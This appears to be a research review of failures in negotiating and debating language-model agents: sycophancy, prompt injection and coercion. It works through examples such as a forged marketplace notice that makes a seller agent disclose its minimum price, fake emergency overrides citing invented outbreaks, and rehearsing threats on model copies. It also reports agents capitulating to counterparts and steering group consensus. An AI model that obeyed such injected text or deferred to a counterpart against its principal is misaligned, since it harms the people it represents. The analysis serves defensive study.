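# Sycophancy, prompt injection and coercion in negotiation and debate between language-model agents

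## How agents negotiate, and three ways it goes wrong

A language-model agent is a language model that acts on someone's behalf over several steps, sending messages and using software tools. Companies and consumers have begun to let such agents bargain for them. Walmart was an early user of automated bargaining. In 2022, it used an autonomous platform to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have renegotiated one by one, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists newer products, including one from Li's employer, Pine AI, that disputes bills by telephone.

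The other side of a negotiation may also use an agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates markets in which agents represent both shoppers and businesses. Each agent reads text that the other side wrote for its own ends, so the other side can exploit any weakness in how the agent reads. The weaknesses that matter most here are that an agent may defer too readily, obey instructions planted in text it should only read, or yield to threats.

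### One text with several authors

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its counterpart is the other agent in the negotiation, which acts for a different principal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principals" in nearly this sense, for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Claude owes the other party in a negotiation honesty and consideration, but it does not represent that party's interests and need not follow instructions from that party's agent.

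Software puts the principal's instructions at the start of a text, and the model continues the text. The software treats the continuation either as a message to send or as a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that makes a program do something, such as submit an offer. When the counterpart replies, the software adds the reply to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the two sides agree on a deal, one walks away, or they reach the turn limit.

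In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, an agent can search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. Shoppers' agents search and pay, while businesses' agents make the proposals. An agent therefore receives its counterpart's words as the result of a tool call, just as it would a web page or a list of search results.

So the principal's orders and the counterpart's sales talk end up in one document. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, explain that developers try to separate them with tags that mark each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. A developer's instructions outrank a user's, and the model should treat a tool's output as information, never as a command. The model has to learn to respect this ranking, because nothing built into the system enforces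 it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases, where programmers can guarantee that a customer's data never runs as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it, whoever wrote it.

### What there is to bargain over

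In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (2026), Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft devised a game small enough to work out by hand. A seller has 10 coffee beans, each worth $4 to it. A buyer has $30 in cash and values each bean at $8. Each side tries to maximize its cash plus the value it places on its beans, so the seller starts with a total value of $40 and the buyer with $30. They have five turns, and tools to make an offer, counter, accept or walk away.

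A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it still does as well as by walking away. Here it is $4 a bean for the seller and $8 for the buyer. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard derives it from the best alternative a party has if the talks fail, which is why a seller with another customer waiting can hold out for more. The zone of possible agreement is the range between the two reservation prices, where a deal leaves both parties better off than no deal. If the buyer's reservation price is below the seller's, there is no such zone, and Rowe notes in *More Terms in Negotiation* that no settlement will follow unless at least one reservation price changes. If the buyer valued a bean at $3, the right outcome would be no sale, because an agent that agreed to any price would leave at least one party worse off.

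Suppose the two sides agree on 5 beans at $6 each. (This deal and the three bad ones below are illustrations worked out from the rules of the game, not observed results.) The buyer spends its whole $30 and gets beans worth $40 to it. The seller takes in $30 and keeps 5 beans worth $20 to it, for a total of $50, up from $40 at the start. Each side gains $10, so the deal is fair in that sense.

The seller does well only if the buyer does not know about the $4, because a buyer that knew could offer slightly more than $4 and wait. But an agent that disclosed nothing could not trade at all. *Loyal Agents* (2026) uses the task to decide what an agent should share. The agent has to disclose the scope, specifications and timing of what its principal wants, and protect facts that the other side could use as leverage, such as the most the principal would pay, an urgent deadline or a lack of alternatives.

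Negotiation researchers call bargaining over price alone distributive, because each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Bargaining over several issues can be integrative, meaning that both sides can gain. For example, a landlord who mainly wants a long lease and a tenant who mainly wants a low rent both benefit if each gives way on the point they care less about. Vaccaro and colleagues, whose negotiation tournament included both kinds of bargaining, call this exchange of concessions log-rolling. With several issues, a reservation price becomes the worst combination of terms a party would accept. The coffee-bean game is close to purely distributive, except that the buyer has a fixed budget and can buy more beans at a lower price.

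*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines whether agents advance their principals' economic interests, rather than whether they bargain as people do. An agent can create value, hand value to the counterpart, or destroy value by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than no deal. Over-concession means giving up more than the principal's interests required. The term is deliberately neutral about the cause, so it includes concessions that result from poor arithmetic.

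### How debate differs

Much of the evidence on deference comes from debate rather than bargaining. In a typical debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise their own. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studies debates among equals, usually settled by majority vote, and debates in which another agent acts as judge. The debaters have no separate principals, no reservation prices and no reason to hide anything. They all want the correct answer, which the experimenter already knows.

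That makes it easy to recognise a mistake when an agent drops a right answer for a colleague's wrong one. It is harder to tell whether a seller that lowers its price from $7 to $6 has made a mistake, because conceding can be part of its job.

Some debates are competitive. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents take turns making short statements and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, sort debates by what the rules reward. Competitive debaters gain by winning over the judge, consensus-seeking debaters by agreeing, and collaborative debaters by adding information about the answer. Only competitive debaters have opposed interests. But debaters rewarded for agreeing may agree on a wrong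 answer, so a debate that rewards consensus does little to prevent the first of the three failures.

### Sycophancy, injection and coercion

An agent is sycophantic when it puts agreeing with or pleasing another party ahead of accuracy or its assigned goal. Researchers first used the term "sycophancy" for chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. Yao and colleagues apply it to debate, where one agent puts harmony with another above its assigned task. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) applies it to bargaining, where a sycophantic agent concedes too early or accepts the counterpart's framing.

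In the coffee-bean game, suppose the buyer's agent writes that it had really hoped to get all ten beans at $3 each, and the seller's agent agrees to keep the exchange pleasant. The seller began with $40 and ends with $30. Neither agent lied or made a threat, and the seller could have walked away without losing anything.

An agent can capitulate without revealing a secret. Li and Shi give the example of an agent selling a used car for an owner who will accept no less than $12,000 and wants that kept private. The agent leaks if it answers "$12,000" when the buyer asks for the minimum, whereas it capitulates if the buyer says "take $11,500 or I walk" and it accepts. Li and Shi describe capitulation as sycophancy in an adversarial setting, since the agent defers to whoever is in the conversation and abandons its absent principal.

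Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction to follow. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview. In a negotiation, the untrusted source can be the counterpart. Suppose the buyer ends its message with a fake marketplace notice instructing all seller agents to state their minimum price and accept any offer above it. The seller's agent replies that its minimum is $4. The buyer offers $4.10 each for 7 beans, about as many as it can afford, and the agent accepts. The seller now has $28.70 in cash and 3 beans worth $12, for a total of $40.70 and a gain of 70 cents.

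Prompt injection differs from sycophancy in the authority the agent gives to the text. A sycophantic agent grants a request to please its counterpart, while an injected agent grants it because it seems to come from someone entitled to give orders.

Coercion is changing another party's choice by threatening or harming it or its principal. Suppose the buyer's agent threatens to publish invented reports of mouldy stock unless the seller sells all ten beans at $3. The seller's agent accepts, and its principal loses $10, as in the sycophantic sale. Someone who saw only the price and quantity could not tell the two sales apart.

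An ordinary ultimatum is not coercion in this sense. A buyer that says "$5 or I leave" threatens only to return the seller to the position in which it has $40. The smear would leave the seller with less than that, which also makes it harder to judge the agent. If the reports would cost the principal $25 in lost trade, accepting a $10 loss is the better option, at least within a single game, and the harm comes from the threat rather than from a miscalculation by the agent.

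| Illustrative deal | Seller ends with | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair: 5 beans at $6 | $50.00 | +$10.00 | +$10.00 | $20.00 |
| Sycophantic: 10 beans at $3 | $30.00 | −$10.00 | +$50.00 | $40.00 |
| Injected: 7 beans at $4.10 | $40.70 | +$0.70 | +$27.30 | $28.00 |
| Coerced: 10 beans at $3 | $30.00 | −$10.00 | +$50.00 | $40.00 |

Huang and colleagues flag an agent as vulnerable when it takes a deal worse than walking away, which for the seller means any price below $4. That rule catches the sycophantic and coerced sales but misses the injected one, in which the seller gained $0.70 instead of the $10 a fair deal would have brought. Scoring the two sides' combined gain would work even less well. Every bean sold adds $4 to the total, so the fair deal would rank last and the sales in which the seller lost money would rank first. To measure what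 the planted notice cost the seller, one has to compare the sale with what the same agent gets without the notice.

### The border with persuasion and deception

Agents also influence one another without orders or threats. Persuasion changes another party's choice through arguments or framing, without lies or threats. Deception changes it by causing the other party to believe something false. Both definitions follow *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes persuasion, deception and coercion by how each acts on the target's decision. A language-model agent counts as believing a claim here if it later makes choices as if the claim were true.

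A buyer is persuading when it truthfully says that its budget is $30 and that a lower price would let it buy more beans. In one of the strategies that Huang and colleagues generated, the buyer instead deceives the seller by claiming that its payment algorithm mathematically cannot go above $2 a bean. Bansal and colleagues class invented restaurant awards and fabricated customer reviews as psychological tactics, alongside other forms of persuasion, but under the definitions used here they are deception because the claims are false.

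Agents can also combine these categories. Smith and colleagues note that a threat may work better with a justification, and that deception and coercion together can make a target think it has no way out. A buyer that threatens to publish a smear but has no means of doing so is using both deception and coercion.

The hardest case is the forged system notice. Bansal and colleagues tested two kinds in their restaurant market. The milder one is written to look as if a restaurant's description has ended and a genuine system instruction follows, telling customers' agents to always choose that restaurant. The stronger one is a fake emergency override with instructions not to contact certain rivals, on the grounds that one has closed after an E. coli outbreak and the FBI is investigating the others for credit card fraud.

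A shopper's agent that reads the stronger notice and avoids the rivals has been deceived if it believed the outbreak was real and decided, on its principal's behalf, that the food was unsafe. If it stayed away because the notice told it to, the notice worked as injection. The second agent is arguably deceived too, since it is wrong about who wrote the order, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes injection as a third party misleading the model. The distinction is still useful because checking the facts would correct an agent that is weighing its principal's interests using false information, whereas an obedient agent has stopped weighing those interests.

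Some evidence suggests that models can obey even without plausible reasons. Ye and colleagues took requests that a model should refuse and attached forged reasoning written in the model's own style. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

In practice, the two are getting harder to tell apart. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people, and that filtering them out amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. An experimenter can still separate the two by running the notice once with only the order and once with only the health scare. Without that comparison, a success rate for the combined text could reflect belief, obedience or both.

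## What theory predicts about each failure

Researchers attribute sycophancy to how developers train models, and prompt injection to how models process text. Yielding to threats has an older explanation from the economics of bargaining, which applies to people as much as to software. The explanation of sycophancy is the least well supported of the three when applied to negotiation, because its evidence comes from models talking to their own users.

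### How training can reward agreement

A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the answer they prefer from each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. If the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model will score agreement highly, and training will make the first model agree more often.

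Perez and colleagues suggested in 2022 that flawed human preferences might cause sycophancy. They had models answer multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves as holding a certain view. Their results did not fully fit this explanation, since large base models already agreed with the user and RLHF neither increased nor removed this agreement.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then tested which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

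The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Yet optimising answers against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

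Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why it can go either way. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y))

where π is the probability before this stage, r is the reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. As an illustration, suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, and the rate rises to 40%. If agreement scores one point less, the rate falls to 8%. A model that began by agreeing 1% of the time would only reach about 3%, so this stage amplifies a tendency that the model already has.

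Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with the reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the winners more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. Both changes were in the predicted direction, though the theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation.

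Ratings cannot be the whole cause, however. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base model to release. They found that shifting towards a wrong claim in the prompt and giving up a correct answer after the user objects have different origins. Even the base models shifted towards wrong claims such as "I think the answer is B", and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. But when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could measure mostly kept their correct answers. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, at every level of initial certainty. If the user named a wrong alternative, these versions switched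 to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

In the Tülu 3 family, the version fine-tuned only on example answers gave way most, and later preference training reduced the behaviour. So in that family, at least, backing down did not begin with preference training. The main tests used small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) that answered with a single letter and faced one objection. A model that reasons at length before answering might behave differently.

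Yao, Parihar and colleagues also point out that counting changed answers can be misleading about how much a claim influences a model. The model changes its answer only if the claim's push toward another answer exceeds the lead its own answer had. Further training increased that lead by a factor of roughly two to twenty, so a model could change its answer less often even though the claim moved it just as much.

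### Different modes behind the same answer

A single sycophancy score might also hide differences in how a model comes to agree. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, propose three modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They tested Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model from Google, on 948 situations involving social pressure, each with four system prompts, one for each mode and one neutral.

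The researchers then examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. From the 14th layer onward, a linear classifier could identify the mode every time. The responses were much harder to tell apart. When GPT-4o-mini sorted them into five conditions, it was right 57.8% of the time overall, but only 18.7% of the time for the conflict-avoiding responses, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

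The classifier may have achieved its perfect score by detecting differences between the four system prompts, which the activations would probably reflect. So Jain and colleagues repeated the test without the personas, using only situations meant to induce each mode, and the classifier still scored 96.7%. But the situations also differ in wording, and the researchers accept that the classifier may be detecting regularities in the text.

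Interventions on the model's activations tested whether these patterns cause the behaviour. Adding the approval-seeking pattern to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the corresponding change in behaviour, compared with 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the patterns from sycophantic runs changed little, which suggests that the model can produce the same output in other ways. If negotiating agents have these modes, two sellers' agents could send the same message cutting the price but need different fixes because different modes produced it. The experiments covered only one small model that was not bargaining, so they don't show whether this happens in negotiation.

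### From users to counterparts

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, by Albayaydh and Zhao, suggests that training for agreeableness gives an agent "a structural incentive to concede prematurely". The paper offers this as a possible explanation, separate from poor reasoning. The explanation assumes that deference learned towards users carries over to a counterpart, which is still an open question.

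There is some reason to think that models also defer to counterparts. The deference in base models is not specific to users, since a stranger's claim also shifted their answers, as did a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it. A counterpart's statement that beans usually sell for $3 could have a similar effect.

The habit of backing down after an objection is a harder case. Models learn it in conversations with a user, whom they are supposed to help. Yao, Parihar and colleagues sent every objection as the user's message, but a negotiating agent may receive its counterpart's objection as the result of a tool call, along with instructions from its principal to get a good price. The agent might treat that objection differently from a user's, especially if its developer has trained it to bargain harder. A direct test would be to send the same objection once as the user's and once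 as the counterpart's, and compare the concessions.

An early concession would not by itself show that an agent is sycophantic. The agent might concede because of bad arithmetic, or because the human negotiations in its training text often end in an even split. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviours even in ordinary chatbots.

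### Why instructions and data mix

The cause of prompt injection is better established. An agent receives its principal's orders and the counterpart's words in the same document. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that whoever wrote the outside data can include their own instructions.

Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases with parameterised queries, which set the structure of a command before the software inserts a customer's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the fix does not transfer to language models. A program can tell a command from a value in a database language because the language has a formal grammar, which English lacks. "Send the invoice" is the same sentence whether the principal or a stranger wrote it, and developers train models to follow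 instructions.

Tags that label each stretch of text help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they create no hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible if a model converts instructions and data into the same kind of internal vector and nothing enforces a separation. The proof does not show how often attacks succeed, and it does not rule out prevention through a different architecture or through outside software that limits what the model can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem, "if attainable".

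A low attack success rate on standard tests is weak evidence that a model is secure. Ye and colleagues note that human testers and adaptive attackers succeed almost 100% of the time against some models with near-perfect results on injection benchmarks. They add that you cannot tell from a model's output whether it mistook who wrote the text or identified the writer correctly and obeyed anyway.

Negotiation makes separation even harder. An agent that summarises web pages could in principle ignore every request in them, but a seller's agent has to answer some of the counterpart's requests to do its job. It should answer "Quote me a price for seven beans" and decline "Tell me your minimum price", although both requests have the same form. A rule against acting on any of the counterpart's requests would therefore prevent the trade as well as the attack.

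The agent needs to let the counterpart's words affect its next offer without letting them change its goals or its permission to disclose secrets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the general form of such a policy, in which the system has to find the instructions inside the data and then decide which ones to follow. This requires judgment, which an attacker can try to mislead.

In the coffee-bean game, the two sides could avoid most of the injection problem by exchanging only prices and quantities, which would leave no room for a fake marketplace notice. But a landlord and tenant who might trade a longer lease for a lower rent have to explain what matters to them, and any channel that allows this can also carry an injection.

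### When yielding to a threat pays

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the classic account of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In it, someone who makes a threat says they will do something that they would rather not do if the target doesn't comply. The threat works only if the target expects them to do it anyway, so they need a way to bind themselves, such as staking their reputation on it. They lose little if the threat succeeds, because they don't have to carry it out, but much more if it fails.

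In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob's agent refuses, spending the $100 hurts Bob but gains Alice nothing in that encounter. Bob's agent could therefore ignore the threat if it were sure that Alice cared only about her money and would never meet Bob again.

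Usually the target is unsure. Let p be the probability that the other side carries out the threat if the target refuses, H the harm this would do, and C the cost of yielding. In a single encounter, yielding pays when

p × H > C

In the coffee-bean game, yielding to the smear threat costs the seller $10 and the false reports would cost it $25, so yielding is the better choice when p is above 40%. At 60%, refusing has an expected cost of $15, so an agent that accepts the $10 loss serves its principal better.

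That calculation assumes that the seller gains and loses nothing if it refuses a buyer who is bluffing. If the bluffing buyer would instead settle for the fair deal, which earns the seller $10, yielding is better only if p is above about 57%. The calculation also assumes that yielding removes the risk of publication. If the buyer might publish the reports even after getting its price, the seller should count only the reduction in risk. With a 10% chance of publication after yielding, the original threshold rises from 40% to 50%.

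Yielding was sensible for the seller in each encounter taken alone, but a policy of yielding gives every buyer a reason to threaten. The coerced sale earns the buyer $50, compared with $10 from the fair deal. Suppose that publishing the reports would cost the buyer $20, and that it always publishes if the seller refuses. Threatening then earns the buyer more on average than offering a fair deal whenever the seller yields more than about 43% of the time. Against a seller known to yield every time, the buyer collects $50 and never pays to publish.

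A buyer that knows the seller will refuse has no reason to threaten, since it would lose $20 instead of gaining $10. Refusing also costs the seller less in the long run if it deters later buyers. A seller that yields loses $10 to each threat, while one that refuses might lose $25 once, which is less than yielding to three threats. But if later buyers never hear about the refusal, the seller may lose $25 repeatedly.

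Refusal also fails when the buyer has already committed itself, does not believe the policy, or wants to look tough to other sellers. The buyer then publishes, and both sides end up worse off than if nobody had made a threat. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless, are meant to limit the damage.

A negotiator's policy is easier to discover when the negotiator is a language model. It is hard to know in advance how often a human will give in, but anyone with access to the model behind a seller's agent can run the same negotiation thousands of times on a copy, varying the threat to look for one that gets past 43%. The copy lacks the principal's private instructions, so the rehearsal may mislead. But if many firms use the same model with similar instructions, a threat that works on the copy may work on many of their agents. An opponent could rehearse flattery or injections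 in the same way.

These predictions describe what an agent should do if it weighs the consequences correctly, but language models might not do so. An agent might yield to an empty threat because it tends to avoid conflict, or resist a serious one because its training discourages giving in to blackmail.

### How one unyielding agent can move a group

An agent can also get its way without threatening anyone, by never changing its position. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analyse this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how opinions change in groups of people. In idw's press release about the work, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of a provider that configures its agent to steer a network's joint decision. The agent keeps arguing through the normal channels, without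 altering anyone's instructions.

In the model, each agent's opinion is a set of probabilities over the possible answers. After each round of messages, it becomes

γ × starting opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × weighted average of the others' opinions]

Here γ is how strongly the agent holds to its starting opinion, and α is how slowly it moves from its current one. The weights in the average represent how much attention it gives each of the other agents.

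If γ is zero for every agent and a single agent never changes its opinion, all the agents connected to it eventually adopt that opinion, even if it is incompetent and has little influence. Each round brings the others a little closer to that opinion, and nothing pulls them back.

When the honest agents do hold to their starting opinions, the attacker needs more. Abedini and colleagues combine γ and α into one number, ψ, the weight that an agent's final opinion gives to others rather than to its own starting point:

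ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

In a group of N agents who all talk to one another, the attacker's opinion makes up more than half of the group's final average if

w > ((N − 2) / N) × ((1 − ψ) / ψ)

where w is the weight that the others give the attacker. Take six agents who give each of their five colleagues a weight of 0.2. If ψ is 0.8, the threshold is about 0.17 and the attacker prevails, with 54% of the final average. If ψ is 0.7, the threshold is 0.29 and the attacker falls short, with 43%. With α at 0.5, this corresponds to raising γ only from 0.11 to 0.18, so a slightly stronger attachment to their first answers is enough to protect the group.

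In a star-shaped network, where all messages pass through a central hub, an attacker at the hub has an easier task. With six agents, it succeeds whenever ψ is above 0.4, no matter how much weight the other agents give it.

To test the model, the researchers ran ten-round discussions of multiple-choice questions with six language models. The agents reported their probabilities each round, and the equation explained 85–98% of the variation when fitted afterwards. When fitted to the earlier rounds alone, it predicted the last three fairly well, explaining 77–97% of the variation. The attacker's position mattered, as predicted. On questions that the honest agents got right without an attacker, an attacker at the hub of a star network turned 65% of initially correct answers wrong, compared with 33% in a fully connected group and 24% from the edge of a star.

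The attention that honest agents paid to an attacker also affected its success. In one test, the system's owner gave each agent a trust score based on ten warm-up questions. An attacker that answered those correctly and then argued for wrong answers raised its success against GPT-OSS-120B from 9% to 95%. The prompts told the honest agents to treat trust scores as the main factor in their decisions, which makes the increase less surprising.

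The researchers estimated γ and α from the discussions themselves, so the good fit does not mean that anyone can predict a takeover before it happens. They also used prompts to make agents more or less stubborn. The honest agents were trying to find a correct answer, not protect a principal's money. A reservation price might work like a strong attachment to a starting opinion, but only if the agent keeps to it under pressure, and we cannot determine from the equation whether it will.

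Groups can also go wrong without an attacker. According to *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), models distort opinions when they pass them on. For example, the GPT models tested exaggerated opinions in both directions, while a Llama model shifted them all downward. Among agents with no attachment to their starting opinions, such distortions could build up into a confident but wrong consensus. Attachment offset most of the error, but the same attachment that helps an agent resist a stubborn attacker also makes it resist a colleague who is right.

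## Debates with known answers

An agent that changes its answer after reading another agent's may have been persuaded by a good argument or may simply have deferred. If the correct answer is known, experimenters can count how often agents switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right, although the correct answer alone doesn't show why they switched. Most measurements of deference between agents therefore come from questions with known answers.

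### The disagreement collapse rate

Yao and colleagues ran such debates in groups of two or three agents, using two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. Some groups were copies of one model and others mixed the two. The agents answered 1,000 questions from MMLU Pro, a hard test that covers many academic subjects, and the whole validation set of CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday matters. In the peer debates, the agents exchanged answers and short explanations over five rounds. When there was a judge, it had to pick one of the debaters' answers.

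Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers only debates in which the agents initially disagree and at least one is right. It is the share of these that end with at least one agent wrong. If 40 of 100 such debates end with all agents right, the rate is 60%, however the other 60 end. When a judge decides the outcome, the rate is the share of these debates in which the judge chooses wrongly.

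The table gives some of the main contrasts. For mixed groups, the single-model column shows the better of the two models.

| Debaters | Test | Single model: accuracy | Peer debate: accuracy | Peer debate: collapse | Judge: accuracy | Judge: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama | CommonsenseQA | 85.01% | 83.70% | 86.36% | 85.25% | 41.18% |
| Qwen, Llama | CommonsenseQA | 85.50% | 81.00% | 80.41% | 86.49% | 35.51% |
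| Two Qwen, one Llama | CommonsenseQA | 85.50% | 85.91% | 43.32% | 86.65% | 59.09% |
| Two Llama | MMLU Pro | 62.90% | 62.00% | 62.14% | 65.60% | 36.84% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | MMLU Pro | 66.46% | 73.00% | 27.46% | 74.20% | 36.84% |

Even a very high collapse rate affects few questions, because most debates do not start with the agents split. In the first row, two Llama agents failed to agree on the right answer in 86% of the debates where one of them had it, and adding a judge cut that to 41%. Accuracy over all the questions differed by only about 1.5 percentage points between the two setups. In two-agent debates on MMLU Pro, the debates on only about 10% of all questions started split and ended without agreement on the right answer.

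The measure also counts unresolved disagreement as collapse. If two debaters each stick to their answer for five rounds, the debate counts as collapsed, although neither deferred to the other. A judge cannot leave a debate unresolved, so adding any judge, good or bad, eliminates this kind of collapse. A judge that tossed a coin between a right answer and a wrong one would score 50%, which makes the 41% figure less impressive. With three debaters, a debate that ends two to one for the right answer also counts as a collapse, even though a majority vote gets the question right.

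The collapse rate is a poor guide to whether a debate was useful. In the third row, adding a judge raised both the collapse rate and the accuracy.

The paper's abstract stresses that sycophancy makes debates less accurate than a single model, but in its results all 14 set-ups with a judge beat the single model, as did 7 of the 14 peer debates. The best peer debate won by 6.5 points. The peer debates that lost were mostly pairs, which have no majority to settle a split. However, a group of three gets three attempts and a vote, while the single model gets one attempt, so some of the gain may not come from debating.

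To link collapse to sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the exchanges and score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). On CommonsenseQA, these scores correlated closely with how often agents abandoned right answers (0.90), and less closely with how often judges chose wrongly (0.64). But they had prompted GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match others. An agent that switched would tend to score high whether it had deferred or been convinced, so the sycophancy scores and the rate of abandoned right answers partly measure the same thing.

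### Peers, or just a second attempt?

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) provided earlier evidence that agents switch from right answers to wrong ones. The study formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each group's accuracy after two rounds of debate with the accuracy of a majority vote on its first answers. This is a fairer baseline than a single model because both results come from a vote.

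Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 combinations of agent group and test, including all ten groups on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy fell most, from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU Pro. Many of the other changes were no larger than their margins of error. Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they gave up right answers most often when no other agent in the group shared them.

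This design cannot show that the peers were responsible, because models also change their answers when someone merely asks again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the change comes from repeated asking. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, and the researchers took 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again three times, starting from its first answer each time: once with no information about its peers, once with their answers, and once with their answers and reasoning.

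With no peers, 37% of the answers changed. Among the agents that had kept their answers, 29% switched to a peer's answer when they saw only the peers' choices. Of these 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Counting every switch as sycophancy would have misclassified many of them.

Discussion made the group no more accurate than private reconsideration did. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.22% of the time at first and 77.35% after each agent reconsidered privately. It was also right 77.35% of the time after the agents read one another's reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with private reconsideration, reading peers' reasoning corrected the majority vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. Other models may behave differently. When asked to reconsider alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash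 changed 12% of its answers on this test and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (*The Cost of Consensus*, 2026) made a similar comparison with teams of ten copies of a small model over three rounds. In one control, the agents revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's. In the other, they read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text in the prompt would have the same effect. GSM-Hard contains arithmetic word problems with large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers five difficult subjects, including college physics and formal logic.

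| Model | Test | One agent, first answer | Debate | Private revision | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
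| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

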